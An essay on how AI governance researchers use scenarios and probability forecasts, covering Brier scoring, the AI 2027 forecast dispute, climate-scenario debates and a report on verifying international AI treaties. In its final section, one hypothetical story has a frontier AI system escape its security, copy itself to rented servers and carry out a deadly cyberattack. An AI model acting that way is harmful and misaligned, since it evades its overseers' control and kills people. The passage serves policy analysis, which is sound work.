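# Using hypothetical future scenarios to justify the focus of AI governance research

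## What scenarios, forecasts and framing choices are

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, surveyed ways governments could check each other's compliance with agreements on artificial intelligence, and used three short stories about possible futures to explain why they focused on such agreements. Other researchers in AI governance, the field that studies how laws, treaties and institutions can steer the development and use of AI, often do the same. They have to choose which problems to work on years before anyone knows which will matter, and a story lets them show readers a world in which their chosen problem is pressing. Military and corporate planners have written such stories, called scenarios, since the middle of the twentieth century.

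A few technical terms recur in the AI versions. A *frontier model* is a highly capable, general-purpose AI system. Some writers use the term for the most capable models of the moment, others for any model above a certain level of dangerous capability. Scher and Thiergart expect *verification*, or checking that the other party to an agreement is keeping it, to be much easier if only the most capable systems are a worry. A *training run* is the long computation that produces a model by adjusting its internal numbers to fit a large body of data. *Compute* means both the chips that do this work and the amount of calculation they perform. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. In *automated AI research*, AI systems do the research on new AI systems. If each generation of models speeds up work on the next, progress could become extremely fast,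 which writers on AI call an *intelligence explosion*.

Some of what these scenarios describe has begun. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that public models succeed half the time on tasks, largely in software, that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025 (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*). The same month, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, most likely because AI was helping with the research (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*).

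### Four terms and one treaty

People can write in several ways about the possibility that the United States and China will one day agree to limit the size of AI training runs.

A *scenario* describes one way the future could go, which its writer offers as plausible but not necessarily likely. For example, a scenario might begin in 2028, when two governments each learn that the other is close to automating AI research. Neither trusts its own laboratories to keep control of the result, and after a year of talks they cap new training runs and let inspectors count chips in each other's data centres. Plausibility is a modest standard. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) require each event to follow from the ones before it, but they allow a story that some readers think exceedingly unlikely, as long as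 nobody can prove it impossible.

A *forecast* is a stated probability that a defined event will happen by a given date, for example a 15 percent chance (an invented figure) that the two countries will have signed a binding limit on training runs by the end of 2030. When the date arrives, we can check whether they have signed. One result is weak evidence about the forecaster's accuracy, since events with a 15 percent chance sometimes happen. But if the forecaster's probabilities are accurate, about fifteen of every hundred events given a 15 percent chance should happen. Nobody can score the scenario above this way, because its writer didn't say how likely it was.

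A *plan* is a set of actions that someone intends to take. A foreign ministry that hires inspectors and pays for research on tamper-proof chips has a plan, and that plan rests on an idea of the future, often one that nobody has written down. Ramirez, Lang and colleagues call this unstated idea the "ghost scenario" in *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*. In one of their cases, planners at Unum Limited, a British provider of employee benefits, looked for the company's ghost scenario in early 2025. The company had been planning for a future it had not chosen. Its executives, the planners found, mostly assumed that current trends would continue, with AI moderately disrupting the job market.

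A *framing choice* is a decision about which actors, risks, level of government and policy goals a piece of research covers. Scher and Thiergart state theirs explicitly. They study international agreements rather than domestic regulation, though they note that many of the same mechanisms would work for both. They cover verification but not enforcement or benefit sharing. They assume that governments play a major part in AI development, that the great powers strongly want to cooperate, and that a cheating state might spend billions of dollars to deceive inspectors.

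These choices affect what researchers recommend. A cluster of 5,000 advanced chips draws about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and a determined state could hide many such clusters and link them for a single training run. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards. They think monitoring data centres may be enough for a regulator who only has to watch domestic companies.

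Scher and Thiergart also concede that their question might not matter much. If export controls on chips and very strong security around AI models preserve the American lead, the US government could control frontier development through domestic law, at least for a while, with no treaty to verify. The value of the research therefore depends on how the future goes. They give stories about that future rather than a forecast, citing deep uncertainty.

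### Deep uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the American economist Frank Knight pointed out that people use the word "risk" both when they can measure the chance of a loss and when they can't. He kept "risk" for the measurable kind and called the other kind uncertainty. When the probabilities are known and there are many ventures, Knight wrote, losses turn into fixed costs. A merchant who knows that two cargoes in every hundred sink can expect to lose about twenty in a thousand voyages and can add the cost to the price. A merchant sending the first ship ever to attempt a route has no such loss rate to use, and neither does a government weighing the first treaty on AI training.

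Lempert and colleagues use a broader notion, deep uncertainty. People face it when they lack, or disagree about, at least one of three things: a model of how the main forces affect each other, probabilities for the model's important variables, or a way to judge how good or bad each outcome would be. They add that the long-term future may depend on factors that are hard even to imagine today, so the list of outcomes may be incomplete. Most of the argument over AI scenarios concerns the model, the probabilities and the missing outcomes, and disagreement over values makes it harder to settle.

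In standard decision analysis, the analyst lists the outcomes of each option, weights each outcome by its likelihood and picks the option with the best average. Lempert and colleagues think this works well for many short-term problems, where there is some solid basis for the weights. Over longer periods, they see two obstacles to getting reliable probabilities. Experts consistently underestimate how likely they are to be surprised, so asking more of them, or asking more carefully, does not solve the problem. And people with a stake in the decision can be expected to choose probabilities that suit the policy they already want. Lempert and colleagues admit that a single decision-maker may well become confident in an estimate, but a treaty needs the consent of many people who will not share that confidence. Some other decision rules, such as looking for a policy that does acceptably well in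 many different futures, do not need agreed probabilities.

AI development has most of these features. Scher and Thiergart think it plausible that AI systems will contribute so much to research that decades' worth of progress happens in months, and they expect that many of the verification mechanisms they describe would fail in such a world. Informed people disagree about whether AI will have that effect on research, so they also give different probabilities. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the forecasters of the AI Futures Project put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published the same month as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a lower figure despite allowing an extra year, about 20 percent for an intelligence explosion that yields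 AI better than any human expert before 2029. Some outcomes may also be missing from the list. For example, Scher and Thiergart mention that a superintelligent system might invent a new way to make advanced chips, which would bypass any treaty that relies on watching the existing factories.

Some things about AI are less uncertain than this. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than twenty factories that can make advanced chips, and chips' performance per watt has grown fairly steadily, by a factor of about 1.6 a year. A researcher who appeals to deep uncertainty should be able to say which part of the question it affects.

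### Where the method came from

Herman Kahn, an American physicist turned military strategist, brought scenarios into policy work at RAND. The magazine strategy+business traces the method to the late 1940s, when Kahn began telling brief stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons. No two nuclear powers had ever fought a war, so there was no record to study. According to *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* (Millett, 2009), Kahn laid out alternative paths to a war with the Soviet Union and convinced the US Air Force that different sequences of events could have very different outcomes, some of them desirable. He treated the stories as strictly hypothetical and attached no probabilities to them.

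Kahn (1967), in *The Use of Scenarios*, defined scenarios as "attempts to describe in some detail a hypothetical sequence of events" that could plausibly lead to some situation. Kahn valued the detail because it forces analysts to work out steps they could skip in an abstract discussion. Scenarios could also serve as artificial case histories where real cases are scarce, as they are for AI treaties. Kahn cautioned, however, that a scenario may help little or not at all with the possibilities it leaves out.

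Some critics complained that scenarios could be so far from reality that they mislead. Kahn replied that analysts do not use scenarios to predict, and that critics could hardly be certain a scenario departed from a reality that nobody yet knew. This is a fair answer, but the same ignorance of the future prevents a scenario's writer from claiming that it is likely.

The oil company Royal Dutch Shell made the method famous. In *Living in the Futures* (2013), Wilkinson, a former member of Shell's scenario team, and Kupers, a former Shell executive, describe how it developed there. In 1965, Shell introduced a computer system for financial planning with a six-year horizon. Many of the company's commitments ran much longer than that, and the system got a lot wrong even within the six years, so executives shut it down in the early 1970s. Also in 1965, with much less ceremony, Shell gave a company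 veteran named Ted Newland a cubicle at its London headquarters and told him to think about the future. Pierre Wack, who had run planning at Shell's French company, joined the effort around 1971. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005) recounts Wack's objection that forecasts are based on the assumption that tomorrow will resemble today, so they work reasonably well while that holds but fail at major shifts, when a company needs them most.

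In 1971 and 1972, Shell's planners wrote scenarios in which power over the oil market passed from consumers to the producing countries, and those countries found it in their interest to cut production. In 1973, months before the Middle East oil embargo, the planners went further and declared business as usual implausible.

Shell's success in anticipating the oil crisis is easy to overstate, because the team issued six scenarios in January 1973 alone, and with that many, one will often resemble what happens. Its 1977 set included "Carter Miracle", in which President Jimmy Carter's moral leadership restores confidence. The team's reasoning about the producers' interests deserves more credit, because it was sound regardless of when the crisis came. The success did not secure the team's position within Shell. Wilkinson and Kupers report that top managers largely ignored the scenarios of the 1980s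 and that the operation came close to closure at least three times. But Shell's approach had a large influence elsewhere. They cite an American government report's estimate that 85 percent of the scenario studies surveyed followed or derived from Shell's process.

### Will, can and how

Newland and Wack, who were planners at Shell, asked only that a scenario be plausible. They knew that American practitioners had come to assign likelihoods to their scenarios after Kahn's early work, and that in France Gaston Berger, Bertrand de Jouvenel and others had developed a form of scenario work that concentrated on what should happen. They wanted neither probabilities nor recommendations in their own scenarios.

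In *Scenario types and techniques*, Börjeson and colleagues (2006) present a similar, widely used classification that sorts scenarios by the question the user wants answered. Predictive scenarios address what will happen, explorative scenarios what can happen, and normative scenarios how someone could reach a chosen target. They acknowledge that Kahn would not have called the predictive kind scenarios, but include it because many practitioners use the word that way. By the definitions above, a predictive scenario with a date and a probability is a forecast.

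A predictive study of the treaty on training runs would forecast whether the two countries will sign it by 2030. An explorative study would describe several ways their relations might develop, some with a treaty and some without. Scher and Thiergart's stories are explorative, since the two present them as plausible but not necessarily as their main predictions. *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's story of a rapid rise to superintelligence, is harder to classify, because its authors are also forecasters and readers have taken it both as a prediction and as an exploration of what might happen.

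Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023), in *Anticipating Impacts*, consider explorative scenarios the most suitable for AI governance. In their survey, news consumers, technology developers and content creators in the European Union each wrote a story of about 300 words on how AI that generates text, images and video might harm the news five years later. Explorative scenarios make sense for this survey because they wanted a wide range of possible harms, not an estimate of any one of them.

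A normative scenario is more useful to a government that has already decided to seek a treaty, because it starts from the target and works backwards. Suppose the treaty is to take effect in January 2030 and rely on chips that can securely report their own location. Scher and Thiergart estimate that developing such chips would probably take at least two years, and that new chips would then need more than another year to make up most of the world's stock. On those figures, design work would have to start by the end of 2026, even though nobody knows whether the treaty will ever exist.

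## Deciding whether the question calls for a scenario or a forecast

Suppose a foreign ministry has to decide this year whether to pay for chips that report their own location, in case a future treaty on AI training requires them. The ministry will want to know how likely such a treaty is, which a forecaster can estimate as a probability. It will also want to know how a government might cheat and what inspectors would need to catch it. A scenario may help answer those two questions, which a probability can't do.

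### Scoring a forecast

Nobody can score a forecast until its target is clear. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) says that a target commonly has to be well specified and unambiguously checkable. "The United States and China will cooperate on AI" fails this test, because two honest people could disagree about whether it had happened. A signed limit on training runs by the end of 2030 comes much closer, although the forecaster still has to say whether an unratified limit counts. Forecasters call the deadline the resolution date and say a question has resolved once the answer is known.

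The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score. It is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives four events chances of 90, 70, 60 and 20 percent, and only the first and third happen, the squared gaps are 0.01, 0.49, 0.16 and 0.04, so the score is 0.175. A perfect forecaster would get 0, and someone who answered 50 percent every time would get 0.25.

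Forecasters can expect a worse (higher) score if they report a probability other than the one they believe. A forecaster who believes the treaty has a 15 percent chance, and says so, has an expected score of 0.1275 on that question (0.15 × 0.85² + 0.85 × 0.15²). Saying zero to sound decisive raises the expected score to 0.15, and retreating to 50 percent raises it to 0.25. The score also depends on how hard the questions are, since anyone can do well by giving low chances to events that almost never happen. It is therefore most informative when several people answer the same questions, or when it can be compared with the score of a simple rule such as "nothing will change".

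An accurate forecast can still be of little use. Knowing that an event has a 20 percent chance does little to help officials judge whether a given action would change that chance, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models largely drafted and RAND staff checked. The ministry has this problem too, because working inspection technology might make a treaty more likely, and a single probability for the treaty doesn't show that effect.

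### Why nobody can score a whole scenario

Each event added to a scenario lowers the chance that the whole scenario will happen. A story might reach the treaty in ten steps, from a warning about a rival's progress to the arrival of inspectors at a data centre. If each step is 80 percent likely given the earlier ones, the chance of the whole sequence is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 percent. That chance rises to about 60 percent if each step is 95 percent likely, and falls to about 1 percent if the story has twenty steps at 80 percent each. Readers rarely notice this effect, and in experiments people have often judged a detailed story more likely than a vaguer one that includes it.

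The calculation depends on estimating the chance of each step given that the earlier ones have happened. Ratification by 2031 might seem 10 percent likely today and 80 percent likely once both leaders have signed. Multiplying the ten chances as they look today ignores how one step makes the next more likely, so the result will be far too low.

The 11 percent is also the probability of the whole sequence of events, not of the treaty alone. The two countries might reach a treaty after an accident, or after a change of government that isn't in the story. The chance of a treaty is therefore at least 11 percent and could be much higher. So it is a mistake to dismiss research on verification because the story that introduces it is improbable, and it is also a mistake to defend the story because each step in it is likely.

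*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional company called OpenBrain as it builds superintelligence, with specific dates and quantities. In Jasmine Sun's interview *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, calls the probability of exactly this scenario "extremely small", because each added claim lowers it. He defends the exercise by arguing that what happens will broadly resemble the story and that the writers learn from writing it.

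While working on the story, the team ran war games, and in one of them the players had very capable AI systems design lie detectors that worked. Two governments could then question each other's leaders every day about whether anyone was breaking an agreement, which made a previously impossible treaty possible. The president in the game also used the device to test the loyalty of officials, which led to a coup and a countercoup. Kokotajlo says the team had not been thinking about lie detectors until then. A researcher on verification can take up the idea without believing anything else that happened in the game, and can ask a forecaster when such a device might exist. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on risks from AI, recommends scenarios partly because they help people find the questions worth forecasting.

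### How well people have forecast AI

In 2024 Convergence Analysis argued that AI governance researchers should use scenarios alongside forecasts, because neither AI experts nor skilled forecasters predict AI reliably. It cited a large survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, in which AI researchers gave widely different answers to the same questions and changed their answers with the wording. Grace and her colleagues warned against treating the results as a reliable guide. Forecasters without AI expertise prefer to start from how often similar events have happened in the past, but no earlier society has built superintelligence, so they have no past cases from which to estimate the chance of keeping control of it.

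One analysis found that users of the forecasting site Metaculus only narrowly beat chance in a 2019 tournament on AI progress. Other analysts disputed that the margin was narrow but agreed that AI questions tend to be harder than most. On yes-or-no questions about AI, the site's Brier score was 0.207, slightly better than the 0.25 for always answering 50 percent.

In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gathered forecasts from 169 people, some of them experts in fields such as AI and nuclear weapons and others "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with what happened. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance, and experts 8.6 percent, to AI reaching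 gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Across four AI measures, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts gave them 24.6 percent.

They were not pessimistic about technology in general. The same people expected machines to capture between 0.32 and 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than assuming no change or extending the current trend. The median of everyone's answers was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat extending the trend.

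Forecasts for 2025 were more accurate, at least on test scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of that year.

| What they forecast | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, real software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
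| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

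The median forecast was almost exactly right on two of the five tests and fairly close on two more. It was far too low on revenue and too high on public concern. Respondents gave a 60 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk rating for cybersecurity, 30 percent for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, and 65 percent for model autonomy. All three ratings went up. These three forecasts have a Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50 percent each time, but three questions are too few to prove much.

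The survey recruited its respondents through social media and an AI newsletter, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Even this unusual group guessed only about half the actual revenue. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters had less good data to extrapolate from for AI's effects in the world than for benchmarks.

Other records are harder to interpret. The State of AI Report, an annual review, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the following year and grades them in the next. Of the 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Because the predictions have no probabilities attached, a reader cannot tell whether the misses reflect poor judgment or a willingness to predict unlikely events.

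Long-range forecasts remain almost untested, and they can change greatly from one survey to the next or with the wording of the question. Sarma and colleagues report that the median expert estimate for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047, between two surveys a year apart. In the later survey, the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116, though the two questions sound similar. Accuracy on short-range questions doesn't show which long-range forecasts to trust either. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on the risk of human extinction.

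A researcher can therefore put some trust in a forecast of next year's benchmark scores, but much less in a forecast of how governments will respond to them. The forecasting questions that have resolved so far are mostly about test results, prices and revenue, so they are little help in judging a forecast about a treaty.

### A story written as a prediction

Most scenario writers avoid these difficulties by claiming only that their story is plausible. Kokotajlo and colleagues instead said they were aiming for "predictive accuracy". They wrote the story one period at a time, each following from the last, then discarded the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than a hundred people. After finishing an ending in which companies and countries race ahead, they wrote a more hopeful branch from roughly the same starting point.

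The title of AI 2027 misled some readers about when its authors expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. In a note added in November 2025, they explained that 2027 had been their most likely single year at the time of publication and that their median dates were somewhat later. The most likely year can come before the median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5 percent chance of arriving in 2026, 20 percent in 2027, 15 percent in 2028 and 10 percent in 2029, and spreads the remaining 50 percent thinly over the following decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance of arrival by the end of that year is only 25 percent, and it does not reach 50 percent until the end of 2029. AGI can arrive on only one date in a story, so a story set in 2027 has no natural way to show the other 80 percent.

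Alongside the story, the team published a statistical model of when AI companies would have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any programming task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, much faster and more cheaply. The simpler version of the model starts from METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, based on how long they take humans, and extends the trend until it reaches a length the forecasters judge sufficient for a superhuman coder.

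A computational physicist who writes under the name titotal criticized the model in June 2025, partly for the shape of its projection. The forecasters gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling of task length takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes about 4 and the third about 3.6, so infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months (4.5 divided by 0.1). On this curve AI can complete tasks of unlimited length in under four years, whether it starts from tasks of fifteen minutes or of a few nanoseconds. The model also matched the past badly when run backwards. Finally, titotal showed that several quite different curves fit the few available measurements, and that their arrival dates range from less than a year away to never.

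In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the forecasters traced the poor match with the past largely to a bug in their code and agreed that one can draw many lines through the data. They also paid titotal $500. They corrected the errors that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had found, and made some smaller changes of their own. Under the settings of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, these revisions moved the model's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55 percent to about 30.

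They defended the accelerating curve and said they should have given it more weight. An AI that beats humans at tasks of every length has, in effect, an unlimited task length, which steady doubling would never reach. They also think that going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks requires fewer new skills than going from one minute to two. These are reasons to expect the trend to speed up at some point, but they are much weaker evidence that it has already started to, or that 10 percent is the right figure.

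The technical dispute reflected a disagreement about whether anyone should act on such a model. Titotal thought that people should not base life decisions on models with so little theory or data behind them, and advised plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. The forecasters replied that people make these decisions anyway, and that without a model they rely on "vibes". Someone choosing whether to go to law school, which costs a lot now and pays off over decades, is betting on when AGI will arrive, even if they refuse to name a date. Extreme uncertainty also isn't enough to settle on a plan, because spreading the chance of AGI evenly over the next thousand years would lead to very different plans from giving some weight to what AI company executives expect.

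That reply is right that some estimate is needed, but a result that moves by more than two years when someone fixes the code should carry little weight. A student who would skip law school at a 55 percent chance but attend at 30 percent should not have relied on it, though the error does no harm to someone who would make the same choice at either figure. The estimates have kept changing, and by late 2026 the same group expected AI to overtake the best human AI researchers in 2027.

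Because the story contains so many dated claims, it can at least be checked in parts. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) does this for the first year. It compares the pace of real events with the story's pace on each measurable claim, and estimates the overall pace at about 65 percent of the story's. Software test scores lagged well behind, with a best result of 74.5 percent by mid-2025 against a predicted 85. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the story. The leading company's advantage over its rivals looked more like zero to two months than the three to nine in the story.

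A grade of this kind involves more judgement than a Brier score. The graders got 65 percent by averaging within categories first, so that the seven predictions about compute, out of fifteen in total, would not dominate. Averaging the predictions directly gives 75 percent, and their median is 84 percent. The graders also marked some descriptive passages as correct while admitting that these were already true at publication. The scenario's first year is also easier to predict than the later ones, and correct guesses about revenue give little support to the part readers remember, the account of an intelligence explosion.

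### The climate precedent

Climate researchers had already argued over whether to assign probabilities to scenarios. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, published forty scenarios of future emissions and declined to say which were more likely. The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001) that policymakers need to know how likely the dangerous outcomes are, and that if experts don't estimate the probabilities, policymakers will make their own estimates with less knowledge.

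Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied the same year in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*. They said natural scientists can estimate probabilities from repeated measurements, but nobody can rerun a century of population growth, politics and invention to see how often emissions end up high. They argued that any figure would be expert opinion that looked like a measurement and could make people forget how uncertain the future was.

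The way people came to use RCP8.5, a later scenario, supports Schneider's fear about readers. Researchers developed it to explore a future of very high emissions, but many scientists, journalists and officials came to describe it as "business as usual", meaning the future to expect if governments did nothing more. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters (2020), in *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, pointed out that it would require roughly a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century, and asked researchers to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely one. The scenario was still useful for studying how the climate behaves under severe warming, but it was a poor basis for estimating the damage that people should expect.

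Something similar can happen to a story about AI, as the confusion over the year 2027 shows. Leaving out probabilities doesn't prevent it. A writer who cannot give a probability can still say whether the story is a best guess, a worst case or one of several possibilities that seem equally plausible.

Grübler and Nakicenovic's objection is stronger when the outcome depends on what readers of the forecast do. If officials give up on a treaty because they learn it has a 15 percent chance of success, the forecast itself makes failure more likely. Forecasters can avoid part of this problem by estimating what would happen if governments took a particular course.

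### Ways to use both

A conditional forecast gives the chance of one event on the assumption that another happens. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 25 percent chance of a serious AI accident by 2030, a 45 percent chance of a treaty if the accident happens and a 5 percent chance if it doesn't. The overall chance of a treaty is 0.25 × 0.45 + 0.75 × 0.05, or 15 percent. A ministry can see from the two conditional forecasts that a treaty is much more likely after an accident, which it couldn't see from the total. It might then prepare a draft treaty now and keep it ready for the months after an accident.

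Sarma and colleagues recommend asking conditional questions and suggest using scenarios to find the conditions. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey that asked such questions, run with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters predicted how much AI progress would speed up, and how society would change, if AI systems achieved certain hypothetical results. People who disagree about when AI will automate research can still compare their views of what would follow, and may find that they disagree less than they thought, or that they disagree about something else.

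Conditional forecasts have two weaknesses. If the accident never happens, nobody can score the 45 percent forecast. The condition may also not cause the result. For example, countries that sign a treaty might have fewer accidents because only cautious governments sign treaties. A forecaster could then correctly predict fewer accidents "if there is a treaty" even though the treaty prevents none.

J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock (2020), in *A Better Crystal Ball*, propose a different link between the two methods. They would have planners write scenarios first and then draw from each one a cluster of smaller questions that forecasters can answer and score. A story that ends in a treaty might produce these:

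- Will the two governments hold formal talks on limiting training runs by the end of 2027?
- Will either government require makers of AI chips to build in location reporting by the end of 2028?
- Will a leading AI company publicly ask for an international limit before then?

No single answer would show that the story is coming true, but several together would shift the odds if each is more likely in one future than in another. Suppose formal talks are 80 percent likely in a world heading for a treaty and 20 percent likely in a world that isn't. Seeing talks then multiplies the odds of the first world against the second by four. If the two countries would hold talks either way, perhaps for show, the question doesn't help distinguish the two worlds, even if it is easy to resolve.

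Many questions in the 2025 survey of 421 forecasters follow from the view behind *AI 2027*, in which automated AI research leads to a rapid rise in capabilities. But AI could reach the test scores in those questions without the rest of that view proving correct. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench sets tidy problems with quick feedback, unlike real AI research, so a high score doesn't mean that AI can automate the field. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* comes closer to the disputed step. For one wave of its regular panel, the institute wrote questions specifically about how AI might speed up its own development.

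The same panel has also assigned probabilities to whole scenarios. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel as a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its first wave, in 2025, described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI does years of research in days or weeks. In the slow one, it remains a useful assistant.

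A scenario has almost no chance of coming true exactly, so the institute asked which of the three would match events best. Each scenario then covers every future closer to it than to the other two, and the three shares can sensibly add up to 100 percent. This loses some precision, since "slow" includes both a future in which progress stops altogether and one with quite capable household robots.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030. It first reported the average answers, 23 percent for rapid progress and 28 percent for slow, as the probabilities of those scenarios, but a predicted vote share is not the probability of a scenario. A panellist who thinks rapid progress is 60 percent likely, and expects everyone to recognise it if it comes, might answer 60 percent, as an average over the possibilities, or 100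 percent, as the most likely vote. The institute corrected its description of the results after critics, including titotal, pointed this out. Anyone who wants the probability of a scenario should ask for it directly and settle in advance who will decide which scenario came closest.

### When one of them is enough

A forecast is enough when people already know their options, can define the event that matters, and would choose differently at different probabilities. Someone deciding whether to go to law school meets these conditions if they can say what kind of AI would spoil a legal career. A regulator deciding whether next year's models will need a harder test meets them too.

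A scenario is enough when the purpose is to discover something, such as a way to cheat on a treaty or a question nobody has asked. It can also be enough when every probability that informed people hold would lead to the same choice. Sarma and colleagues compare this with defence planning, where officials prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They advise planners to pick scenarios that are plausible, consequential and poorly prepared for. But more scenarios will pass that test than any government can afford to prepare for, so planners usually still have to judge likelihood when they set the budget.

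Researchers who use a scenario to argue for one line of work over another also need a forecast. Scher and Thiergart, for example, concede that their work matters less if the United States keeps its lead, and a scenario in which rivals catch up cannot show that this outcome is more likely. Convergence Analysis makes the general point that when a strategy works in some scenarios and fails in others, someone has to judge which group is more likely. That judgement can be rough. A ministry that would pay for the chips even if the chance of a treaty were only 5 percent does not need to know whether it is 15 or 30 percent.

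## Stating what a story is meant to justify

How likely a future has to be depends on what a writer uses it to justify. A story in which the United States and China sign a treaty on AI training could be used to justify a small grant for research on inspections, a decision to fund that research ahead of everything else, or the treaty itself. Justifying the treaty may require a much stronger story than justifying the grant, so the writer should state which of the three the story is meant to support.

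Scher and Thiergart are fairly careful to say what their stories are meant to justify. They present the three stories in their appendix only as futures "where this work could be relevant", and they state their framing choices, so readers can check each story against each choice.

### Three stories and the choices they support

The attack story begins in the late 2020s, when AI systems take over a significant part of AI research. The American and Chinese governments each merge their AI companies into a national project. One frontier system gets past its security, copies itself to many rented servers and carries out a cyberattack that knocks out critical infrastructure and kills hundreds of people. Governments delete every copy and conclude that much worse is coming. Ideally they would stop developing AI altogether, but each fears the other will carry on, so they agree to limit the size of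 new training runs. Each then needs a way to check that the other is complying.

In the war-threat story, set in early 2026 (a date now past), an American company working with the US government builds a system that can do almost any job people do remotely. The United States has about 80 percent of the world's AI chips, and no other country steals the system. China fears the Americans will use it to start an intelligence explosion, and threatens war. The two countries then make a mostly one-sided deal in which China checks that American development is moving slowly. In return for its restraint, China might get older AI models or a share of American growth.

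The superintelligence story takes place in the 2030s. An American company automates AI development and uses the result to solve the main technical problems of alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend). Its superhuman AI then sets up a worldwide monitoring regime to stop anyone from building misaligned systems. The AI has much better ideas about monitoring than Scher and Thiergart do, but putting them into practice still takes trust, political support and years of engineering, and early reports like theirs turn out to have helped.

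A story can include a framing choice without justifying it. One can test whether it does by changing the choice and seeing whether the problem in the story goes away. American law could have restrained American laboratories in the attack story, but Chinese laboratories would have carried on, so the story supports Scher and Thiergart's focus on international measures rather than domestic regulation. The story also has governments leading AI development, but the two countries would still want to check on each other if private companies ran the projects. It therefore gives little reason to assume that governments will lead.

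| Framing choice | Attack | War threat | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| International agreements, not domestic rules | Supports | Supports | Supports, if monitoring has to be global |
| Governments lead AI projects | Present but not essential | Present but not essential | Absent, since a company leads |
| States are the likely cheats | Supports | Supports, with the United States as main suspect | Left open |
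| Strong political will to cooperate | The attack creates it | Fear of war creates it | Necessary but unexplained |
| Verification, not enforcement | No support | No support | No support |

None of the stories gives a reason to study verification without enforcement. Each regime would need some way to respond to a government that cheats, and in the war-threat story the obvious response is the war that the deal was supposed to prevent. Leaving enforcement to other researchers may be sensible, but a story about the future can't show that.

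The stories also don't match the report's main example of a policy, a limit on large training runs. Scher and Thiergart chose this example because large training runs are a rough proxy for dangerous development and a limit on them is easier to analyse than more ambitious goals. But the damage in the attack story comes from a finished system that copies itself, and in the war-threat story China fears what the Americans will do with a system they already have. Inspectors who watched only for new training runs would miss both dangers. Scher and Thiergart accept that agreements may later have to cover running models as well as training them, and they expect this to be difficult to monitor. Their stories suggest that running models deserves more attention.

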